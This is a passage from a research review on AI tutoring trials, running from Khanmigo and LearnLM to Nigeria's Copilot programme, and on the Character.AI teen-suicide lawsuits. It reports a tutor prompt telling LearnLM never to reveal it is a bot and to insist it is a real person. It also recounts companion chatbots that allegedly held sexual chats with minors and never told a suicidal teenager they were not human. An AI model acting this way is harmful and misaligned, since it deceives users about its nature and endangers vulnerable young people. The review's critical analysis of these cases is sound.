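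Study time probably matters more for homework than it did in either the Turkish or the Middlebury trial. Both groups at Middlebury spent about 33 minutes on the task, because they had few other ways to use the time. At home, a student who finishes early can stop. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes warn that their result doesn't mean widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. They also describe a study by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) of Chinese secondary students, in which the loss from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as their classmates scored the same.

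American data suggest a similar effect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from an online maths platform for schools and colleges, covering almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Students could easily paste text problems into a chatbot, but problems built around a graph were harder to enter. Their time on text problems fell relative to graph problems, and so did their scores on text problems in supervised tests. The researchers couldn't see who had used a chatbot and didn't assign students at random. But the records cover millions of answers from ordinary use, which a classroom trial can't provide.

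The model's age is a weaker explanation for the exam losses. GPT Base, which got half of the high-school maths worksheet wrong, is badly out of date, and a current chatbot would get nearly all of it right. That would help students who read the explanations. Students who copy would mostly just hand in better worksheets, since the wrong methods in GPT Base's answers don't seem to have caused the losses. Correct answers would also give them even less reason to think. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, but it compared ChatGPT-3.5 with ChatGPT-4, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

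The study is also limited by its setting in one school, where more than three quarters of the students had two parents with college degrees and 62% had a private tutor. Students with less help elsewhere might gain more from a guided AI tutor, or lose more by copying answers. The researchers found no clear difference in exam effects between students with and without private tutors, but results from one school are weak evidence that no difference exists.

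### Explaining the work and doing it

Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, looked for stronger evidence in a Stanford University collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education. Only 52 met their standard for establishing cause and effect, up from 20 in an edition published eight months earlier. Many of the other papers were surveys or descriptions that were not designed to measure an effect, but the standard also excluded most of the papers that were. Of the 868 papers new to the collection, 201 reported trials or similar comparisons, and 32 of those met the standard.

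Few of the 52 studies are about children or teenagers in ordinary American schools. The earlier edition had none on students' use of AI in those schools, and the new one adds five. Most of the new research took place in colleges. None of it shows whether learning gains last beyond the short term.

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use helps consistently. They suggest this difference as a possible reason why the Turkish students did worse with AI and the Middlebury students did better, though they note that nobody has established it. It is the best explanation available because it accounts for the copied answers in Turkey, the essay advantage that disappeared at Middlebury and the homework losses in China, without assuming that teenagers are fundamentally different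 from 20-year-olds.

A company can't simply turn that into a rule that chatbots should withhold answers. The review describes a trial by Cao and colleagues (2026) in which 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. Some received the correct answer and an explanation at once, while others got encouragement and hints before the answer. The students who got the answer at once scored higher on the test afterwards. They had already attempted the task, so the answer corrected their work rather than replacing it. A good default would treat them differently from a student who pastes in a blank worksheet.

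Extra teaching instructions don't guarantee a benefit either. Fütterer and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot with 241 German students in grades 7 to 9, an age group that most trials don't include. Adding prompts about study strategies or about why the subject was useful didn't improve learning compared with a standard chatbot.

Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the guidance may explain why GPT Tutor did better than GPT Base while the German prompts made no difference. The Turkish teachers had supplied a solution and a list of likely mistakes for every problem. A general-purpose chatbot with a study mode normally has no such notes on a student's worksheet. It can now usually work out the correct solution, but it lacks information about the mistakes a particular class keeps making. Schools can supply that information if they choose the tutor and write its instructions, but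 they then have to get students to use it, which proved difficult when 18 middle schools in Tennessee tried Khanmigo.

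## Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools

Khanmigo, the AI tutor that Khan Academy launched in 2023, gives stuck students hints and questions instead of answers. Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low ran a two-year randomized trial of it in Hamilton County, Tennessee, a school district that includes Chattanooga. They found that maths scores rose slightly, but most students rarely used the tutor, so the gain probably came from ordinary practice.

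### Remedial maths with a chat window

The trial covered the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years and took place in remedial sessions for students in grades 6 to 8 who were behind in maths. The sessions ran for 25 to 40 minutes a day, with a teacher or specialist and roughly four to eight students. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. This gave them 53 clusters, each consisting of one grade in one school. Students in 28 clusters used Khan Academy, and those in the other 25 carried on as usual.

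Khan Academy matched the exercises to each student's latest score on MAP, a maths test the district gives three times a year. Students could open Khanmigo by clicking an icon on the exercise page, then type a question or click a suggested prompt.

In 14 of the 18 schools, the comparison grades also used practice software, such as IXL or Zearn, in at least some sessions. None of it had a chatbot. The trial therefore compares Khan Academy plus Khanmigo with a mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and other software. No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

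### A small gain for $15 a student

In the first year, students in the Khan Academy grades scored 0.02 standard deviations (SD) higher than the comparison students, no clear difference. In the second year they scored 0.08 SD higher, enough to move a median student from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. The average over both years was 0.06 SD a year, which was of borderline statistical significance.

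Practice time also rose, from 5.7 hours per student in the first year to 10.8 in the second. Students still averaged only about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, although the timetable's daily sessions allowed for more than two hours. Assemblies, testing and staff absences took up some of the remaining time. The average also includes students who had caught up and left the remedial programme. Those still in it averaged 45 minutes a week in the second year.

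By spring 2026, about 40% of the students in the trial had left the programme. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis because students left when they did well. If Khan Academy helped some students catch up and leave, comparing only those who remained would exclude the students it helped most.

But students who have left no longer get the lessons, which dilutes the measured effect. To estimate the effect of a full year of participation, the researchers divided the second-year gain of 0.084 SD by the share of time that students had spent in the programme, about 60%, which gives 0.14 SD. The calculation assumes that students got no benefit after leaving. If they did, 0.14 SD is too high.

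The licence costs about $15 per student per year, and the district was already paying staff to run the sessions. Intensive human tutoring produces bigger gains but costs far more. For a district that already runs remedial sessions, Khan Academy looks like a cheap improvement. The main remaining doubt is that the practice may have suited the MAP test especially well, because MAP scores also determined which exercises students got. The researchers planned to check the result against Tennessee's annual state test, but those scores weren't ready when they published in August 2026.

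### Why the AI probably added little

Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, summarized the trial as finding no extra benefit from AI. That claim is stronger than the design allows, because the trial had no group using Khan Academy alone. Oreopoulos and Low rely on indirect evidence instead.

They compare their result with a study by Taryn Eames and colleagues, which used the same MAP test to measure gains from Khan Academy practice without Khanmigo. Eames and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 SD in classrooms that used the time most efficiently. At those rates, the 10.8 hours that students practised in the second year would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD without any AI, and the actual gain was 0.084 SD.

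That result is near the top of the range, even though Eames and colleagues found smaller gains per hour for weaker students. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that supervised sessions made the practice more efficient. Khanmigo could also have contributed, and the margin of error is too wide to rule that out.

Among students in the Khan Academy grades, those who mastered more skills per week improved more. Students who chatted more with Khanmigo also did slightly better, but that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. Students chose how much to practise and chat, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the trial. The best reason to doubt that Khanmigo contributed much is that students used it so little.

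### What students typed

For the second year, the researchers matched students' messages to their exercise records. The data cover 563 students and about 100,000 exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Of these students, 96% tried messaging Khanmigo, but the median student used it on about one practice day in three and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

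Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages into five types. The examples are their paraphrases of real ones:

| Type of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Maths question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Low effort, including requests for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
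| Off-task | 9.3% | A request for an essay on the history of pizza |

The short answers could show students doing the minimum, but a tutor that keeps asking questions will also get a lot of short answers. Some students clearly wanted the solution, though. One argued that there was no point in redoing a problem they had already got wrong, so Khanmigo should just give the answer.

Use was low even though these students had free access, scheduled time and a teacher in the room. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the technology already works as a tutor for keen students but most students don't use it that way. As with GPT Tutor in Turkey, withholding answers stopped students from copying them but didn't make students want help with the steps.

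### When the tutor began opening by itself

For most of the trial, students had to click an icon to open Khanmigo. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed the default so that the tutor opened by itself shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it, either across all exercise sessions or in sessions where they made a mistake. Students who started a conversation also didn't send more messages.

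The trial can't isolate the effect of this change. The researchers didn't randomly assign any students to keep the old setting, so they could only compare use before and after the switch. The switch also came between terms, as schools were regrouping students for the remedial sessions. If students were getting tired of Khanmigo, the new default could have prevented a drop in use, and the records would still show no change. There is some sign of this, since students still in the programme practised more per week in spring than in the previous autumn but didn't chat more.

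Spring 2026 also had the largest test-score gain of the five terms, but chance could explain the differences between terms. The switch to the new default is an unlikely cause, since students didn't message Khanmigo more often.

I don't find the lack of change very surprising. Teenagers on Instagram stay in a restricted account if they do nothing. After 29 January, the new default in Tennessee opened a chat window for students, which saved them one click, but they still had to type or click something to get any tutoring.

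### Sal Khan's reply

Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, had already acknowledged that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for many students. In the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he compares it to a tutor who waits at the back of a classroom for students to ask for help, which most won't do.

Khan responded more positively to the trial in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, arguing that 0.14 SD is the number to focus on and that 0.06 and 0.08 understate the benefit. He correctly points out that most of the comparison grades had software too, so Khan Academy was being compared with more than worksheets. But he says 0.14 comes from isolating the students who stayed in the programme for the whole second year. The researchers deliberately avoided that comparison and instead got 0.14 by rescaling the 0.08.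 It's a reasonable estimate for a student who stays all year, but a district deciding whether to buy the software should expect something closer to 0.08.

Khan accepts that students used Khanmigo infrequently and partly blames an interface that waited for them to ask. The lack of change after 29 January suggests that opening the window isn't enough to fix this. Khan Academy has since made bigger changes. According to its *Learning in the Open*, only about 15% of students with access engage with Khanmigo, and a redesigned version offers help when students need it. The 15% figure is much lower than the trial's 96%, which counted anyone who sent at least one message during a year of scheduled sessions.

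The new version also prompts students to explain how they reached an answer. Khan acknowledges in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that students can still ignore it. Khan Academy planned to move all its partner districts to the redesign in summer 2026, after the trial had ended, so the Tennessee results don't show whether the redesign works.

### A tutor that steps in after mistakes

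In March 2026, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested a more active tutor in the same district (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026). They built a maths practice platform called NUMI and tried it with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8. Each student used it for one class period and took a short test without AI about a week later.

Half the students got a version without AI, which showed a worked solution after a wrong answer. The other half got an AI tutor that took them through the solution step by step after their first mistake, whether or not they asked. They could also click a button for help with the first step. The tutor then offered two possible steps, one based on a likely misunderstanding, and the student had to choose.

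The researchers also randomly assigned students to one of two rules for moving on. The mastery rule required three correct answers in a row, while the other rule let students move on much sooner. The researchers thought students would pay more attention to the AI's help if they had to solve the next problems without a mistake.

Without AI, the mastery rule raised the share of students who got three correct answers in a row on the first exercise by 29 percentage points. But those students did no better on the test a week later. Some may have guessed the answers, and others may have understood the method but forgotten it.

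Adding AI to the mastery rule looked more promising, because students with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake. But they took almost three minutes longer to get back to a correct answer, so fewer of them reached the later problems. The AI also affected which students made mistakes, so comparing only those students is less reliable than comparing the full groups.

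Among students under the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with AI correctly answered the test question that matched the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without it. A gap that large would appear about 6.5% of the time if the AI made no difference. It's also the clearest of several test results, which makes it easier to overrate. Without the mastery rule, AI had almost no effect on test scores. Oreopoulos was suitably cautious in FutureEd's *From the Field*, saying there were "at least some hints that it has some positive value".

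The effect on use was much clearer. Mastery students with AI went through an average of 2.3 guided solutions in the first exercise, and 42% typed at least one substantive message about maths. By default, students who made a mistake got tutoring even if they did nothing else. But the experiment had no version that waited for students to ask, so it can't show how much stepping in automatically contributed. NUMI also ran for only one lesson, so the experiment can't show whether students would tolerate automatic help for a whole year.

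### Human helpers for younger children

Another option is to have a person encourage students to use the software. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tested this with an AI reading tutor in two American school districts. One trial involved 174 children in grades 1 to 5 at after-school programmes, with programme staff as helpers. The other involved 181 children in grades 1 to 3 during the school day, with middle-school students as helpers. The researchers randomly assigned some children to work with a helper in a small group and the rest to use the software alone.

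The plan was at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Among the children without a helper, 39% in the after-school trial and 47% in the in-class trial never used the software. Average use, including those children, was about 2 minutes a week after school and 5 minutes a week in class. The company that makes the software says children usually need at least 30 minutes a week to benefit.

Helpers raised use by about 1 minute a week after school and 4 minutes a week in class, even though they spent part of each session chatting with the children. Over the whole study, students gained roughly 22 extra minutes after school and 98 in class. Reading scores didn't improve, but there was no reason to expect them to with so little extra practice. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, Carly Robinson said the trials never got close to the amount of use needed to find out whether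 the tutor works.

The children who used the software on their own were more likely to be high achievers and less likely to receive special education. Simply making an AI tutor available at school may mostly help the children who need it least.

Six-year-olds don't control their own timetable, however. The researchers don't know why use was so low, but teachers may have given some children other work during the sessions, which a better chatbot wouldn't fix. In Tennessee, students did spend half an hour a week practising, because the practice replaced the usual content of an existing lesson.

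### Changing the problems instead of the chatbot

A trial in Taiwan tested a way to tailor the problems students got, which didn't require them to ask for help. Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, studied 770 students from ten Taipei high schools in a five-month Python programming course. All the students had the same AI tutor, which was set up to avoid giving answers until a student had made a real effort. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

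Cognitive Tutor also chose problems to suit the student, but the standard method behind such software uses only whether an answer is right or wrong. This works badly for programming. Students rarely get a program right on the first try, often because of a typing error, so the software would never rate them as having mastered anything.

The Taipei algorithm uses more information. An LLM reads each student's attempts and chats, and estimates how many serious attempts the student needed and whether they were trying to understand the problem or just get the answer. From this, the algorithm estimates the student's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems and gives the student the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted result. After each problem, it updates its estimates and repeats the simulation.

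Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken in person without devices. Beginners gained about 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The trial doesn't show whether the chatbot itself helped, since both groups had it.

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive sequence spent longer on each one, by about three minutes according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. Chung and colleagues think this extra effort explains the higher scores. They also had an LLM rate the students' conversations with the chatbot, and the adaptive group's conversations were more focused on understanding. So a default that students didn't have to think about may have improved how they used the tutor.

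Chung and colleagues describe the gain as equivalent to six to nine months of schooling. They divide the 0.15 SD gain by 0.20 to 0.30 SD, one estimate of how much students learn in a school year. I wouldn't rely on that conversion, because the exam covered only this course and tests like that usually show bigger effects than broader ones. Angel Chung, who led the study, told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

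The students were also very different from those in Tennessee: they had volunteered for a course with a certificate they could use in college applications, and many were highly motivated. Students who are behind and don't want to be there may not put in the extra effort, however well an algorithm chooses their problems. Ken Koedinger, a developer of Cognitive Tutor, is trying another approach for such students, using AI models to alert remote human tutors when a student is losing focus. He told The Hechinger Report that his team is "having more success".

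## AI tutoring supervised by adults in Britain, the United States and Nigeria

Koedinger's alerts bring in a human tutor only when a student seems to need one. Other researchers have given adults a bigger role. In a British trial, students saw an AI model's messages only after a tutor had approved them. In an American trial, the AI made suggestions that only the tutor could see. In Nigeria, teachers ran after-school sessions in which students typed messages to a chatbot.

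All three trials found some benefit. But none had a group that used the AI without adult supervision, so they can't show how much the supervision contributed.

### Checking every message in British maths lessons

Eedi is a maths platform that British schools use in class. Its questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option matches a common misunderstanding, so the software can guess why a student chose it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a seven-week trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. Google supplied LearnLM, a version of its Gemini model trained for teaching.

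The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a prewritten hint after a wrong answer and the other 74 to get a typed chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose whether the tutor worked alone or supervised LearnLM by approving, editing or replacing each of its drafts. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The figure rises to 76.4% with edits of one or two characters, which were nearly always to an emoji. After the hint or chat, students tried the same question again and later moved on to a new topic:

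| Help after a wrong answer | Right on the second try | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better measure of learning, since students answered that question before getting any help with it. LearnLM's lead over tutors working alone was 5.5 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better. Eedi said in a press release that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support, but acknowledged in its newsletter that this was a small first study and not definitive proof.

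The comparison with hints has a different problem, which is that the researchers counted a chat as a hint if the student cancelled it before the tutor's first message. Students who cancel may be in a hurry or not very interested, which would make hints look worse than they are. This shouldn't affect the comparison between LearnLM and tutors alone, because students didn't know which they would get.

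The trial also measured success on the next topic only when students reached it the same day, so it doesn't show whether the learning lasted. Eedi and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, began a larger trial in April 2026, with 1,525 students in ten schools. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it runs for 12 weeks, uses a standardized maths test and was due to report in summer 2026. Under the registered plan, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each student gets the same kind of help throughout, which should show whether small gains add up. But a human still vets every AI message, so even an excellent result wouldn't show whether a school could do without the tutor.

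Other British evidence is less favourable. The Tes article *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reported in December on a study in which one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. The researchers called the evidence for AI tutors "lacking" at a time when the government was planning to provide such tutors to disadvantaged students.

### What the tutors changed

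After the trial, the tutors reviewed the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. One draft accepted 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9. Another contained a stray word in Chinese characters. Five errors is about 0.1% of all drafts, but the review did not cover drafts that tutors had approved unchanged, so five is a minimum.

Pacing accounted for 44% of the tutors' edits, or about 80 edits for every factual error. LearnLM tended to ask students to explain an answer they had already got right. One tutor described the typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" The tutors often let the student go. It's unclear whether this helped, because explaining an answer can be good practice, but a student who is fed up may stop trying. Khanmigo's users in Tennessee didn't much want its questions either, and no tutor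 was editing those questions.

Another fifth of the edits changed the tone. LearnLM had no record of earlier chats, for example, so it couldn't greet a student as someone it had already helped twice that week.

The trial presented the tutor to students as a person. LearnLM's instructions gave it a human name, told it never to reveal that it was a bot, and supplied the reply "please remember you are speaking to a real person!" for rude students. The researchers had explained beforehand that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of chat. The claim to be a person was at least partly true, because a teacher approved each message. If a company removed the teacher and kept the instructions, the chatbot would be falsely telling 13-year-olds that it was human.

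### Suggestions that only the tutor sees

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that leaves the human tutor in charge of the conversation. The trial took place in spring 2024 with FEV Tutor, a company that provided typed online tutoring to schools. The trial covered 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6, in 4,136 sessions. The researchers gave the tool to about half the tutors, chosen at random. Students often switched tutors, so the same child could have a tutor with the tool one day and one without it the next.

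A tutor who wants help clicks a button. The software replaces names with placeholders and sends the lesson topic and the ten most recent messages to OpenAI's GPT-4. It then shows the tutor three possible replies based on different strategies, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. The tutor can edit one, ask for others or ignore them all. The researchers wrote GPT-4's instructions by drawing on recordings of experienced teachers thinking aloud about how to respond to a mistake.

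Students passed the short quiz at the end of a session 66% of the time when their tutor had the tool and 62% of the time when the tutor didn't. For the lowest-rated third of tutors, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. This suggests that weaker tutors benefit most, though the difference in effect between weaker and stronger tutors wasn't statistically significant. Tutors used the tool in only 29% of the sessions where they had it.

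The trial found no effect on maths scores at the end of the year. That isn't strong evidence against the tool, since most students had little contact with tutors who used it. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated the effect of a full year. Over 30 sessions, a quiz pass rate 4 percentage points higher means 1.2 more quizzes passed. Each quiz passed is associated with a test score about 0.02 SD higher, which gives 0.024 SD in total.

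That gain is less than a third of the second-year gain from Khan Academy in Tennessee, and the estimate assumes that passing a quiz causes the higher score. But the tool costs only about $20 per tutor per year, so even a gain this small could be worth the money for a district that already employs tutors.

The researchers were based at Stanford University. Rose Wang, one of the two lead authors, also worked part-time with FEV Tutor to build the tool into its platform.

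### After-school English in Nigeria

The biggest reported gain comes from Benin City in Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) studied an English programme in nine public schools in June and July 2024. Students, typically aged 15, volunteered, and the researchers chose at random who got a place. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Students worked in pairs at a shared computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free general-purpose chatbot that ran on GPT-4 at the time.

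Teachers gave each pair an opening prompt that told Copilot to act as a tutor and help students think instead of just giving answers. The pairs then typed what they liked while the teacher walked round keeping them on task. Supervision was much looser than in Britain because about 15 pairs were typing at once and nobody could check each reply before students read it.

The headline gain was 0.31 standard deviations, on a test that combined English with questions about AI and digital skills. The programme taught its students about AI, including how to use Copilot and why not to trust everything it wrote, and gave them hours of practice on a computer. The comparison students got none of this, so the combined score overstates how much the chatbot improved students' English.

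The gain was 0.24 SD on the English questions alone and 0.21 SD on the schools' own English exam. The exam result is more convincing because the schools ran the exam independently and it covered material from outside the programme.

Even the English result has weaknesses:

- Only 64% of the students offered a place and 50% of the comparison group took the final test. De Simone and colleagues adjusted for the missing students in two ways and still found a gain.
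- One large school supplied about a third of the sample. Without it, the gain on the combined test falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD.
- The comparison students got no extra lessons, while the others were offered 18 hours of them.

The extra lessons are the most serious problem. De Simone and colleagues doubt that time with a teacher explains the gain, because human tutoring does little in groups that large. But students also had 18 more hours to practise English, and the trial had no group that spent those hours on ordinary exercises, which would have shown how much Copilot added. The Turkish trial did have such a group, which used books and notes and did better than the students with ordinary GPT-4. The two results don't really conflict, since a chatbot session can be better than no session but worse than one with a textbook.

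De Simone and colleagues equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. The figure is so large because their conversion assumes that a normal Nigerian school year adds only about 0.16 SD. They also project that a full year of the programme could add 1.2 to 2.2 SD, assuming each extra day helps as much as the one before. Projections that large warrant caution, since Bloom's two-sigma claim did not hold up.

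The researchers all worked for the World Bank, which lends to governments for projects like this one. The Mastercard Foundation provided funding. Another World Bank team later reran the analysis and got the same results, according to the reproducibility package by De Simone and colleagues (2025). The rerun makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't make up for the missing students or the missing comparison group.

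### What supervision costs

The main resource that supervised AI tutoring needs is adult time. After the British trial, Google and Eedi ran an informal simulation in which six tutors handled chats while six others played students, with a new chat starting every minute until the tutor couldn't keep up. Tutors working alone managed 2.3 chats at once, and those supervising LearnLM managed 3.5. But each supervised chat took 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so chats per hour rose only from about 35 to 41.

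At a typical British rate of £35.29 an hour for an online tutor, the cost per chat fell from £1.00 to £0.86. Running the model accounted for less than half a penny of the £0.86, and the tutor's time for the rest. Using AI with a tutor checking every message therefore saves about 14%, but removing the tutor would save almost the entire cost, which gives a company with a supervised AI tutor a strong financial reason to stop supervising it.

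Looser supervision is cheaper. The Nigerian programme cost about $48 per student for the six weeks, including development, and one session served about 30 students. But a teacher watching 15 screens will miss things that a tutor reading every draft would catch. Even the tutor may start to skim after approving hundreds of good drafts in a row.

Supervision also ends when the company that provides it stops serving schools. FEV Tutor shut down in January 2025, citing financial problems, and students lost their scheduled sessions, according to a notice from Charles County Public Schools, one of its customers. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Major Virtual Tutoring Provider Shuts Down; Experts Cite Lack of Evidence* reports that another large company, Varsity Tutors, has since stopped serving schools.

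The privacy risks depend on the design. LearnLM's prompt contained the student's first name, year group and predicted quiz score. Tutor CoPilot removed names, but Wang and colleagues warn that phone numbers or personal stories in a chat could still get through. For this reason they gave GPT-4 only ten messages from the chat, although tutors in early tests preferred its suggestions when it was given more of the conversation.

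Students also lose privacy from the supervisor. This hardly matters when they are learning fractions, but it matters a lot for the many young people who ask AI about their health or bodies. Some of them would stop asking if a teacher had to approve the reply.

In *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Burns (2026) concludes from these trials and the Harvard one that the best model appears to be humans and AI working together. That may be right, but showing it would require a trial that compares the same AI tutor with and without an adult. For now, safety is a stronger argument for supervision than test scores are.

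### Why a clean record in maths doesn't cover a chatbot at home

The trial found no harmful drafts among 3,617, which is reassuring about supervised maths chats on Eedi but doesn't prove that the risk is zero even there. If one draft in 1,200 were harmful, a trial of this size would still have about a 5% chance of finding none.

The bigger problem is that conversations at home are very different. On Eedi, the chats in the analysis started only after a wrong answer to a maths question, and a typical one lasted about eight turns. LearnLM received the question, the correct answer and the likely misunderstanding, along with instructions to end the session if the student was rude or had finished. Eedi says its tutor is "not a general-purpose chatbot". Students had little reason to bring up self-harm or ask for a romantic role-play, and a teacher would have seen any such message.

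A 14-year-old alone with an open chatbot at 10 pm can bring up either, and can carry on for hours or come back every night for months. Finding out how the chatbot responds requires sending it those messages, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers do. Learning trials also mostly don't look for emotional effects. The earlier edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that causal research had left students' emotional and social development largely unexamined.

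The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds school trials, plans to test Gemini's guided learning mode in England in 2027, with 13- and 14-year-olds using it for maths homework. The trial should provide better evidence on homework, and its main measure will be how much maths the pupils know.

A supervised default also needs a rule for when no supervisor is available. Eedi's tutors were on call only during lessons, and a student who cancelled a chat got a prewritten hint, which poses very little safety risk. A company could also give prewritten hints whenever no tutor is on call, such as at 10 pm. If it let the AI continue alone instead, students would be using a product that none of these trials tested.

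## Character.AI: companion chat opened to teenagers, then closed

For about three years, teenagers could talk to Character.AI's chatbots at any hour, for as long as they liked, without adult supervision. The company closed these chats to under-18s in November 2025, after several families had sued it over suicides and other harm to their children. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

### How the characters work

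Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google employees, founded Character.AI in 2021. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that users made most of the company's characters. To make one, a user writes a name, a greeting and a description of the character's personality, then publishes the character for others to talk to. An LLM generates the character's next line from that description and the conversation.

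The same model can therefore play a cartoon hero, a jealous boyfriend or a doctor. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists celebrities, children's cartoon characters and self-described psychologists and therapists among the available characters.

Chats with a Character.AI companion have no set end, unlike sessions with a maths tutor such as LearnLM, which is instructed to stop when the student is done. Users talk with the same character for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, as TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, which gave it a strong incentive to keep people talking.

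The terms of service set a minimum age of 13 in the United States and 16 in the European Union, but the company relied on the birth dates users entered. By March 2025 people had created more than 21.6 million American accounts, and over 2.1 million of them, about one in ten, had a declared age under 18. These figures come from a court notice by a group of states, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarizes. The true share of minors is presumably higher, since the count misses those who entered an adult's birth date.

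At first, teenagers had an open default, with much the same chat as adults. In December 2024 the company gave under-18s a separate model with tighter limits on romantic and suggestive replies, but this restricted default lasted less than a year.

### Sewell Setzer III and his mother's lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots, especially one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had recently rehired both founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

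The chats are the best-documented part of the case. The complaint quotes romantic and sexual exchanges, and messages in which Setzer mentioned suicide. Garcia also made two allegations that the logs alone cannot establish: that the company had designed the product to make children dependent on it, and that the chats caused her son's death.

Setzer had been struggling with his mental health (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). A boy who is already unwell may turn to a chatbot for comfort, and the chatbot may make his condition worse.

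Garcia (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that the characters' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". She also said that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it wasn't human and that he should get help from a person.

Two families in Texas also sued, alleging that characters had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and exposed a younger girl to sexual content. In Colorado, the parents of Juliana Peralta sued over her suicide at 13. The parents of a 16-year-old brought a similar case against OpenAI over ChatGPT, which wasn't built for companionship.

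### The court's ruling on speech

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred it. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued in part that courts had repeatedly dismissed claims that a film, song or game had led a minor to suicide, and that a win for Garcia would violate other users' right to receive what the characters wrote.

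In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case and let the claims against Google go ahead. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output.

The ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points to the words "at this stage", which left the judge free to change her mind later. FIRE, a free-speech group, criticizes her in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* for "only a cursory analysis" of the constitutional question.

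Conway also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction matters for default settings because a missing age check or crisis alert is a design choice, even if everything the characters say turns out to be protected speech.

At this point in an American lawsuit, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would justify a trial. Conway therefore made no finding about what caused Setzer's death.

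No jury considered the question either. In January 2026 the defendants agreed "in principle" to settle (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The agreement covered Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, and the terms weren't immediately available. A settlement isn't evidence that the company caused the deaths, because companies also settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

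### How companion chat could harm a teenager

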